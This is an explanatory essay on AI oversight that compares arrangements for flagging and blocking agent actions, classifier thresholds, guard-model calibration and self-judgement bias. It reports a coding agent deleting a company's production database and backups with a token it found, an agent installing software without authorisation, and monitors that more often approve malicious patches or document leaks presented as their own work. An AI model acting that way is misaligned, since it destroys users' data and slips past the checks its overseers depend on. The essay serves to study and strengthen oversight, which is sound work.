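# Separating Detection from Enforcement in AI Oversight

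## What detection and enforcement mean in AI oversight

AI oversight means checking what AI systems and the organisations behind them do, and stepping in when something goes wrong. Detection is the checking. It produces flags, which are reports that a case may be a problem, with or without a score or a recommendation. Enforcement is a response that binds the party flagged, such as blocking an output, stopping an AI agent, banning a user or halting a release. One party can do both jobs, or an organisation can have one party (the detector) raise flags and let another (the decider) choose the response. Criminal justice divides the work this way between police and courts, and companies between auditors and managers. With AI, the same choice comes up inside software, where the act in question may be over within seconds.

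### One deletion in five steps

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that runs a rental management platform. In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, said that a single call to the cloud provider Railway had removed the database and its backups. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had been fixing something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's API (the interface through which programs send it commands) ran the deletion at once,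 as it would have for any script with a valid token. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since recovered all the data, though the OECD entry records significant data loss.

No overseer stood between that agent and the database. In a slightly different case, there is an overseer, and an agent fixing a bug is about to delete a database that it treats as a test copy but that several teams share. There are five steps between the agent's command and the resolution of the case.

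The overseer has to notice the command, preferably before it runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts a checkpoint between the agent and every tool it can use. Each proposed action comes with a record of who delegated the task and whether the instruction came from the user or from something the agent had read. Working products check fewer actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate classifier model checks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, while shell commands and calls to outside services go through it. The classifier would also check our deletion, using a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to err on the side of blocking.

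The next step is assessment, which determines whether the flagged command is really a problem. Auto mode runs the classifier again on whatever the filter flagged, this time with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested the filter alone and then the whole sequence on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The filter alone raised false alarms (flags on harmless cases) on 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the oversteps. Adding the reasoning cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, though 52 cases is a small sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A party can easily see that a command deletes a database, but may not have the information to tell whose database it is or whether anyone agreed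 to its deletion.

Choosing a response is a separate step, because two people can agree about the danger and still disagree about what to do. The overseer could refuse the command and let the agent look for another way, attach a warning, or end the session. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a third outcome to "allow" and "deny": sending a lawful but consequential action to a human. The choice depends on how hard the deletion would be to undo, what harm a delay would do, and who would bear the loss.

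Something must then carry out the decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the actor choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different. They were different at PocketOS, where the agent chose the deletion, its user had wanted something else, a token on disk supplied the authority and Railway's API did the deleting. To prevent the deletion, a refusal would have had to take effect somewhere along that chain.

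The last stage is review, which checks whether the flag and the response were right and whether anything is still broken. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) documents a system in which one agent installed a software package without authorisation. A separate oversight agent, built on a different model, found and removed the package during a routine check the next morning. It missed a corrupted registry and 107 unauthorised directories, which were found only in a forensic review days later. Late review of this kind can repair some damage, but it does little about irreversible actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that retrospective oversight alone will not be enough where such actions, including changes to production databases, leave an unacceptable risk. Whether the deletion in our example counts as irreversible depends on the infrastructure. At the time, Railway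 gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its dashboard, but no time to undo one made through its API. The company has since extended the 48 hours to the API.

### Three separations

A call for "independent oversight" of an AI agent can mean several things, and an organisation can fully satisfy one meaning without satisfying the others.

The most familiar demand is to separate an agent from whatever oversees it, so that an agent fixing a bug does not also approve its own deletions. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) recommends that the model handle the task while a separate layer, with access to the organisation's records, handles compliance. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the auto mode classifier so that they cannot lead to a bad approval. The principle also applies to people. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*,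 Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) argue that the team tuning agents for performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion or the triggers for sanctions.

None of that settles whether the monitor that flags an action should also decide what to do about it. In auto mode, the model that finds a deletion dangerous also blocks it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Auto-review, which combines the two roles in the same way. Idowu and colleagues sketch a way to separate them in markets where AI agents trade with one another. An agent that flags a suspicious pattern in a rival's bids collects a bounty only if a human or automated overseer verifies the flag. The overseer is needed because an agent that profits from flags may learn to file false ones against its competitors.

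When security engineers separate "decision" from "enforcement", they usually mean a different split, between the decider and the mechanism that executes the decision (a "policy enforcement point"). *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls this principle "Adjudication-Enforcement Separation". A single decision point with access to the agent's intent and the session so far rules on each action, and existing infrastructure such as firewalls and identity systems carries out the ruling. In the design this replaces, each of those systems makes its own decision on partial context. However, a firewall that executes a ruling exercises no judgment, so a company could adopt this architecture throughout and still have one model both detect and decide.

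A decision can also fail to stop an action if it isn't connected to the mechanism that enforces it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action stays executable, from an effective gate, where the rejection changes what the agent can do next. If a database owner clicks "reject" in a tool with no connection to Railway's API, the rejection doesn't stop the action.

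### Four arrangements

A detector can have full power, no power, or something in between. Four arrangements cover most of what organisations do, and how well the shared database works depends on the arrangement.

The detector may itself decide whether to block an action. In auto mode, the classifier refuses the deletion and gives the agent its reason, and the agent then looks for a safer route. No one else is involved until the classifier has refused three times in a row, or 20 times in a session. The system then stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. A false alarm makes the agent retry once, but a missed deletion destroys the database because no one else checks the command before it runs. This arrangement has worked on larger deletions than the one in our example. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a session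 in which the company's agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

Under a preset response, people choose the response in advance and a flag triggers it automatically. Auto mode has a few of these, which Anthropic calls hard denies. For example, the classifier is never supposed to approve sending secrets outside the organisation, and a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add their own rules. If one forbids agents to delete any production database, our command fails whatever the agent's reasons, even when deletion is the right thing to do. The people who wrote the rule have made the decision, although they never see the case. Some discretion remains, because a model still has to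 judge whether this database counts as production, and someone has to pick the threshold, the score above which the response follows.

An interim hold gives the detector a smaller power, which is to impose a temporary, reversible stop until another party rules. A monitor freezes the deletion and escalates it, meaning that it passes the flag to someone with more authority or context. Here that is the database's owner, who knows that other teams use the database and refuses the deletion. The agent's other work can continue in the meantime. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes software that traces which planned actions depend on the held one and lets the others proceed, since organisations are tempted to narrow the scope of oversight if it halts everything. A hold also needs a rule for what happens when the owner does not reply in time, because allowing the action by default makes the hold only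 a delay, while refusing it by default leaves the final decision to the detector.

Finally, a detector may have the power only to recommend. Auto mode works this way at one point, when a helper agent returns its results to the agent that delegated the work. If the classifier finds something suspicious in the helper's history, it attaches a warning and passes the results on. In our case, the monitor would tell the developer that the database looks shared and advise against deleting it. This would help only if the command waited for her answer, because nine seconds is too short for her to read the message. But a recommendation that makes the command wait is also a hold, whatever the organisation calls it. Recommendations without a hold suit slower decisions, such as whether to release a model next month.

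### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An organisation chart shows who has formal authority, but not whose view prevails.

Their model has a superior and a subordinate who each investigate a set of possible projects. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. An uninformed one accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because overruling him blindly risks something worse. The subordinate's choice therefore goes through unexamined with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, though he has no right to decide anything. Before the cost of her own effort, the superior can expect

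*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*,

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that value she can expect from his favourite. Rubber-stamping is sensible for someone who does not know better, and its price depends on how far the two parties want the same thing. Overload and urgency both shift real authority downwards, by leaving the superior less chance to inform herself. A developer who understands one permission request in ten (*E* = 0.1), facing an agent that always has a proposal (*e* = 1), leaves nine decisions in ten to the agent.

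Permission requests in coding tools are close to this arrangement. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command, which is a hold with the user as decider. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully users check them. Better evidence comes from a study in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The gap may be narrower for users protecting their own code, which the testers were not, and Anthropic has a product to promote. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes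 to production infrastructure. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that attention depends heavily on what the system asks and how often. Even an attentive user may lack the necessary facts, and *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* notes that a confirmation request achieves nothing when the user does not know which files are sensitive.

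When the decider loses real authority, another party gains it. If a developer approves a coding agent's bare request to delete something without reading it, the agent has in effect authorised the deletion itself, and the watcher is no longer separate from the watched. If she follows a monitor's recommendation just as automatically, the detector decides, even though the arrangement appears to let it only recommend. The detector can also lose authority. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks altogether, and a classifier with full power to block has no authority in a session where it never runs.

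### Where the choice arises, and how to judge it

The choice of whether to separate detection from enforcement arises at several levels of AI oversight. A safety classifier is a model that scores inputs or outputs for prohibited content, such as instructions for making a weapon, and is usually linked to a preset response. An agent monitor is a model or person that watches an AI agent's actions step by step. Internal audit is a unit inside an organisation that gives those who govern it assurance, meaning an independent, evidence-based opinion on whether controls work. It reports on managers but has no management role itself. A board oversees the managers and may be able to stop a model's release, but it relies on others to tell it when there is a reason to do so.

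Five tests help compare the arrangements at any of these levels. Bias concerns whether the deciding party has a stake in the answer, or has already committed itself to one by raising the flag. Quality of information concerns who knows the relevant facts, such as which teams use the database, and how much is lost or withheld when one party reports to another. Collusion is cooperation between the watcher and the watched, or between two overseers, against the party they serve. Speed matters because a ruling that takes an hour cannot prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds, unless something holds the command in the meantime. Accountability concerns who must answer for the outcome and whether that person could have changed it. Having a human decide does not guarantee accountability. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the human overseer may become a "liability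 sponge", held responsible for failures that no one in that position could realistically have prevented.

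## How a threshold turns a flag into a decision

The reasoning step in Anthropic's auto mode classifier cut false alarms but raised misses. The step may have made the classifier better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, or it may only have made the classifier require more evidence before blocking. Signal detection theory, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) traces to radar work during and after the Second World War, measures these two effects separately. A detector uses evidence to tell cases apart, but deciding how much evidence should trigger a response requires weighing the consequences of misses and false alarms, about which the detector may have no information.

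### Accuracy and the threshold

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain the theory with a simplified test for glaucoma, a disease associated with high pressure in the eye. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. That overlap limits the test's accuracy however a doctor reads the gauge, but she can choose the threshold above which she treats patients. If she treats everyone above 30, she misses some disease and alarms some healthy patients. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also raises more false alarms.

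A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of real cases a detector catches against the share of harmless cases it flags, for every possible threshold. A more accurate detector has a higher curve, while changing the threshold only moves a detector along its curve. Swets and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who recalls every woman with at least a 5% chance of breast cancer, catching 80% of cancers and alarming 20% of healthy women. If she lowers the threshold to 2%, she might catch 95% and alarm 50% with the same skill. The change is worthwhile only if finding 15 more of every hundred cancers justifies 30 more false alarms per hundred healthy women.

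In auto mode, the reasoning step probably changed both the accuracy and the threshold. If the scores of harmless and dangerous actions follow bell curves of equal width, a common textbook assumption, Anthropic's figures put the averages of the two curves about 2.9 standard deviations apart for the filter alone and 3.6 apart with the reasoning step. On that assumption, the reasoning step improved accuracy and also moved the threshold towards letting actions through, but Anthropic's sample of dangerous actions is too small to pin down either distance.

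### The cost rule

The usual way to set a threshold is to choose whichever response has the lowest expected cost, a principle that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states for machine learning. Let *p* be the probability that a case is a real problem, *C* the cost of responding when there is no problem, and *L* the loss from failing to respond when there is one. Responding carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and holding back carries an expected loss of *pL*. Responding is better when

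(1 − *p*)*C* < *pL*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 1% if a missed problem is 99 times as bad as a needless response. The formula assumes that a correct response prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only part of the loss, *L* should include only that part.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *L*, which differs from one response to another. A more accurate detector produces probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so fewer cases fall on the wrong side of the threshold, but the threshold stays the same.

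### One million conversations

Suppose a chatbot company screens one million conversations, 100 of them dangerous. Its safety classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and raises false alarms on 0.5% of the rest, so it flags 95 dangerous conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones. Only 1.9% of the flagged conversations are dangerous, because harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by 9,999 to 1.

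Medicine has the same problem with rare conditions. Swets and colleagues describe HIV screening among company employees, about 0.3% of whom had the virus. An employee who tested positive on both the screening test and the confirmatory test still had only a 13% probability of being infected.

A needless review takes a few minutes of staff time and reduces the user's privacy. If missing a dangerous conversation is 99 times as bad, the company should review any conversation with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. The flagged conversations exceed that threshold, so all 5,095 should go to human reviewers. Counting each needless review as one unit of harm, reviewing them all causes about 5,000 units and prevents 9,405.

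A ban needs a higher threshold than a review because a wrongly banned user may lose an account that her work depends on. If a missed danger is only four times as bad as a wrongful ban, the threshold is 20%, and a flag with a 1.9% chance of being right falls far short. If each wrongful ban counts as one unit of harm, banning everyone flagged would do about 5,000 units of harm to prevent 380. If a missed danger is equally bad in both cases, this ratio and the one for reviews imply that a wrongful ban does about 25 times as much harm as a needless review.

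To justify bans on its flags alone, the classifier would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 0.5% to below 0.04% while still catching 95% of the dangerous conversations. Human review can justify bans without that improvement. If reviewers confirm 90% of the real flags and mistakenly confirm 2% of the harmless ones, about 86 dangerous and 100 harmless conversations remain. A confirmed flag then has a 46% chance of being real, well above the threshold for a ban. This argument for a second party holds even if the first is unbiased. Reviewers add the evidence that the classifier lacks, provided that they are not misled by the same features as the classifier.

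One score can need several thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system for customers whose software uses GPT-5 and later models. A classifier sorts their requests by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly score high, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access to the model. The repetition gives OpenAI more evidence before it takes the harsher step. More serious responses, such as referring a user to the police, need their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes trained human reviewers taking part before the company alerts a teenager's parents to signs of acute distress.

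The thresholds also depend on how common the problem is, unless the score already takes that into account. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make this point about scientific inference, and it also applies to the email filter proposed in *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026). The filter can clear an email, send it to an analyst, escalate it to a specialist, or block it automatically in a way that staff can undo. It blocks an email only if its score would place it in roughly the top 0.5% of legitimate emails. This caps the share of legitimate emails that the filter blocks, but not the share of blocks that are mistakes, which also depends on how many of the emails are legitimate.

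In their tests, one scoring model at this setting caught 99.2% of malicious emails and blocked 0.3% of legitimate ones. About 87% of the blocks are correct if 2% of incoming mail is malicious, but only about 3% are if the rate is one in 10,000, as in the chatbot example. If a company moved the filter from email to chat without changing the tiers, almost all of its blocks would be mistaken, even though the published error rates would be the same.

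### Who draws the line

A threshold determines how many harmless cases an organisation will act against to stop one harmful case. Whoever sets it makes part of the decision, even if someone else has the formal right to decide. The manufacturers of the HIV tests that Swets and colleagues studied chose the thresholds when the tests screened donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint, and left them unchanged when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. Prevalence ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If each kind of error did the same harm in both groups, a positive result should have required roughly 3,000 times stronger evidence for the donors than for the clinic visitors. One drug company turned down software that would have let physicians choose a suitable threshold.

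Builders of AI guard models, which are safety classifiers made from language models, hold a similar power. *TWGuard* (2026) notes that these models usually output "safe" or "unsafe" at a fixed threshold instead of a continuous score. An organisation that installs one therefore adopts the builder's judgement of how bad each kind of error is, along with the model's ability to detect unsafe content. The organisation can sometimes recover a score from the probability the model gave to its chosen word, as *TWGuard* does, but only if the software exposes that probability.

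Even a statistical method that looks neutral involves a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two thresholds for each of its guardrail classifiers. One maximises the Youden index, which is the share of harmful cases caught minus the share of harmless cases flagged. In a stream with one dangerous conversation in 10,000, this threshold is the best choice only if a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. The other threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the classifier misses none of those examples. This treats a miss as worse than any number of false alarms, and a single mislabelled example can lower the threshold for everyone.

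Letting individual detectors set their own thresholds also creates a problem. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to look for the kind of cracks that form in aircraft wings. Swets and colleagues report that false-alarm rates among the 121 technicians who used ultrasound ranged from zero to almost 100%. Accuracy varied between bases, but the technicians also differed enormously in how much evidence they needed to call something a crack, so a plane's chance of staying in service would have depended on who inspected it.

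A detector's scores may also be too coarse for the threshold a decider wants. Bista and colleagues asked two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was malicious. Across the whole collection, Claude used 11 distinct values and GPT-4o used 10. With any target false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, the GPT-4o filter caught the same 56% of malicious emails. At a target of 5%, it caught 89%. Averaging three varied runs gave finer scores but took three times as much computation.

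The size of the review team can limit where the threshold is set, regardless of other considerations. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false-alarm rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails to analysts, and 1.5% sends about 750. If the analysts can't review the extra 250, some flags will go unread.

In the chatbot example, suppose the reviewers can read 500 of the 5,095 flags. If they start with the highest scores, the score of the 500th flag is the real threshold. Under the cost rule, a threshold *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a needless response. If the 500th flag has a 6% chance of being real, the company is behaving as though a missed danger were about 16 times as bad as a needless review, although its policy sets the ratio at 99. A finance manager who sets the headcount may determine this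 ratio without seeing the policy. If the reviewers instead read flags in order of arrival, they will reach only about nine of the 95 dangerous conversations.

### Reporting a probability instead

One remedy is for the detector to report a probability and for whoever acts on it to weigh the consequences of errors. Philosophers of science have argued over a similar proposal since the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, observed that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A scientist needs to be very confident, for example, before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient. Critics replied that scientists need only assign probabilities and can let others decide what to do. Rudner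 had anticipated this reply and thought the same problem would recur, since settling on a probability also means accepting a claim.

The developers of a classifier must still decide when its probabilities are good enough to use. But reporting a probability transfers a good deal of power to the person who decides what to do about a flag. Unlike a bare "unsafe" label, a probability lets her set one threshold for review and another for a ban, change either when the consequences of errors change, and check the probability against outcomes.

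The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the cases scored at 20% turn out to be real. A detector can rank cases well without meeting this standard. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found them overconfident. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The best model averaged 14.4% on users' prompts, and the best on AI responses averaged 11.4%. On one set of adversarial prompts, the guard model WildGuard classified very well (an F1 score of 92.8%) but had a calibration error of 34.9%.

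Newer guards have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of about 9% for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, and finds that some of the strongest classifiers still give less reliable confidence estimates. Asking a guard to reason before it answers can make the problem worse. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that one such guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which leaves a decider almost no room to adjust the threshold. When limited to a 1% false-alarm rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful cases.

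Na's own guard, which doesn't reason, has a calibration error of 4.3%. When it refers the half of cases it is least sure about, its error rate on the rest falls from 17.2% to 5.5%. A well-calibrated score makes this gain possible, but with a million conversations, the guard would refer 500,000. That is far too many for human reviewers, so most would have to go to a slower model.

Good calibration on a benchmark may also fail to carry over to real use. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the cases are harmful. A score of 99% there means that the evidence favours harm by 99 to 1. In the chatbot's traffic, where harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, the same evidence gives a probability of harm just under 1%, which is not quite enough even for human review. A decider who treats the 99% as the real probability would ban the user. In most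 organisations, the detector's developer has to correct the score for the real base rate.

### Paying for honest numbers

If the detector is a person or an outside firm, the decider also needs a reason to believe the reported probability. A scoring rule can provide one by paying the forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens. The obvious rule, which pays an amount equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, encourages false reports. A reviewer who thinks a conversation has a 2% chance of being dangerous would expect to earn the most by reporting zero, and so would never report a rare danger.

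*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls a rule "proper" if a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her true belief. The standard example is a penalty equal to the squared error. If her belief is *p* and she reports *r*, her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is out of her control, and the second is zero only when *r* = *p*. She therefore loses least on average by reporting her true estimate, but the difference can be very small. If a completely wrong report costs $1,000, reporting 0% instead of 2% costs her 40 cents on average, even though it changes the decision from review to no review. A logarithmic rule is much stricter here, because the penalty is unlimited when something she gave zero probability happens. Another option, which *A Consequentialist Critique* recommends for evaluating classifiers,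 is to score forecasts only over the range of thresholds that deciders might use.

Proper rules assume that the forecaster cares only about her score. A detector who also cares what the decider does has a reason to misreport the number, most familiarly by exaggerating it to get action. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the chance of rain passes a threshold, and a weather forecaster related to the hall's owner. The forecaster is most tempted to lie when her true belief is just below the threshold, because a small lie can then change the decision. In the chatbot example, a reviewer who believes 18% and reports just over 20% gets the user banned for the same 40 cents.

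Boutilier proposes subtracting from the forecaster's pay whatever she gains from the decision. She then has nothing to gain by changing it, so a proper score gives her an incentive to report her true belief. This requires the decider to know what she gains, and if the decider's estimates are slightly off, a small incentive to lie remains. Keeping the threshold secret also reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it, since the forecaster can guess. When the true probability is near the threshold, misreporting it does limited damage because the two responses are almost equally good. At a true probability of 18%, the expected net harm of the mistaken ban is only about a tenth of the harm of banning a user known to be innocent.

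Scoring a forecast also requires an outcome, but if a ban stops a user before he does anything, nobody learns what he would have done. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a decider who acts on forecasts can still reward honest forecasts about the action she takes, but that no proper scoring rule can strictly reward honest forecasts about the actions she rejects. A reviewer who says that a banned user would otherwise have caused harm is making a forecast about a rejected action. To test such forecasts, a company would have to leave some flagged users alone and watch what happened, which it can justify only where the possible harm is small.

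## Bias in the party that decides

Human reviewers improved the chatbot company's bans because they added evidence that the classifier lacked. The traditional argument for a second party is about bias instead, as in the legal maxim that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. Applied to oversight, this argument depends on four premises, all of which must be true. The first is that raising a flag commits the detector to the view that something is wrong. The second is that this commitment distorts the detector's judgement about how to respond. The third is that a second party, who did not raise the flag, judges with less distortion. The fourth is that this improvement outweighs the knowledge lost when the case is handed over.

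### When a flag becomes a commitment

Someone who flags a case only for review is claiming very little. The chatbot company reviews any conversation with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, so whoever flags conversations under that policy expects almost all of them to be harmless and has no position to defend when they are. An analyst who has spent a month building a case that an agent sabotaged its task has more reason to defend her conclusion, because her colleagues will remember it.

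Research on Swedish prosecutors suggests that formally accusing a suspect biases them more than the earlier suspicion does. In *From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019) gave 40 prosecutors eight cases. The prosecutors decided whether to arrest the suspect in some cases and learned of a colleague's decision in others. They weighed the evidence fairly evenly until they pressed charges, and then leaned towards guilt. Students who did the same exercise leaned towards guilt at every stage if the suspect was under arrest, so experience may help professionals keep an open mind for longer.

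### What commitment does to judgement

In a similar experiment, 64 Swedish judges read eight scenarios, then rated the evidence and decided whether the defendant was guilty. When the judges had ordered the defendant's detention themselves, they rated the evidence as stronger and were more likely to convict than when a colleague had ordered it. But the judges chose whom to detain, so this difference is not direct proof that commitment distorts judgement. A judge detains the defendants whose cases already look strong to her, and she would probably still find those cases strong later even if the detention order had no effect on her thinking.

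Language models allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can erase a model's memory of its first answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and then let it revise its choice. A placeholder sometimes hid the first answer. The model changed its mind 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. If it received no new information, it never changed a visible answer, and its confidence in that answer was about 21 percentage points too high. With the answer hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see.

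In an easier task, the experimenters replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one, and the model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying.

The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt that an uncommitted judge is always better. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer and a fictitious second model disagreed with that answer, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the evidence warranted and ended up 30 points too low. When Gemma could see the answer, its confidence ended up only 9 points too high. Commitment made Gemma too resistant to changing its answer, but it also offset a tendency to overreact to disagreement. These are older models answering trivia questions, so the percentages may not carry over to current monitors.

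### Models that judge their own work

Most research on AI self-judgement is about models grading their own output, where the risk is leniency, as when auditors review their own work. A detector that rules on its own flags would be more likely to be too harsh. The grading studies are therefore most relevant to whether an agent should oversee itself, but they also show how large these biases can be and what reduces them.

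*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how models rated code patches and other actions in the conversation where they had produced them and in a fresh conversation where a user presented them. Some patches followed malicious instructions hidden in the code, and in one setting a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the monitor's own earlier work. In simulations where an agent could leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

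Ratings from a fresh conversation ranked a working patch above a broken one about 99% of the time, compared with 89% for ratings that a model gave in the same response as the patch. The models inflated the scores of their broken patches the most, so a developer could not restore the lost accuracy by moving the threshold. That would work only if commitment raised every score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

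A developer can largely avoid this particular problem without a second model by moving the action into a fresh conversation, whereas giving the model more time to reason had no consistent effect. Clearing a language model's memory therefore lets it partly substitute for a separate party, which isn't possible with a human detector.

Clearing a model's memory doesn't remove blind spots that come from training. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge outputs against yes-or-no criteria, including some that a program could verify. They divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On a test of following instructions, the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly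 above 1. On a coding test, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, the open-weight GPT-oss-120B had 6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.8, while a few models showed no clear bias.

GPT-5's ratio sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on the coding test, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It rarely passed another model's broken code, so even a moderate error rate on its own code would produce a high ratio. Some of those errors may also not be favouritism, since a model that overlooks a bug while writing code may well overlook it again while checking. A judge with different training would help in either case. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Judges also favoured models from their own family, so a company that has one model check another from the same developer gets less independence than it may expect.

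The bias is hard to measure because a model's outputs may deserve the higher scores it gives them. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore compares the model's scores with those of an independent judge, such as a human expert, and uses a regression to adjust for some judges being more generous than others.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so writing style could not reveal who had made each selection. Self-preference disappeared without labels, but when selections were labeled, the judges raised their scores for those marked as their own and lowered them for those marked as another's, whether or not the label was true. Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling a model who had written a patch usually changed its rating by less than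 half a point out of ten. Labels may matter more when a task has no right answer, as with story ideas, than when code contains an identifiable flaw. Removing labels takes little effort, so a company can do it before researchers settle the question.

### How the law treats combined roles

The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, bars staff who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it. The officer who presides over the hearing can't report to them either. In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the Supreme Court said that a fundamental purpose of the Act was to curb the practice of having one person act as both prosecutor and judge. The officer at Wong's deportation hearing had not investigated him, but the Court found a breach of the Act because the officer's job included investigating similar cases. The Act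 exempts agency heads from this separation, so they may approve a prosecution and later rule on it.

The Constitution requires less. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board investigated a doctor and then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that combining investigation and adjudication does not by itself violate due process. A challenger has to show more, such as circumstances that make prejudgement unusually likely. The Court observed that judges issue arrest warrants and then preside over the trials, and that nobody considered this unconstitutional. The experiment on Swedish judges gives some reason to worry about that practice, though it can't show how much of the effect comes from commitment. *Withrow* has remained the accepted view for decades, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement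 Proceedings*.

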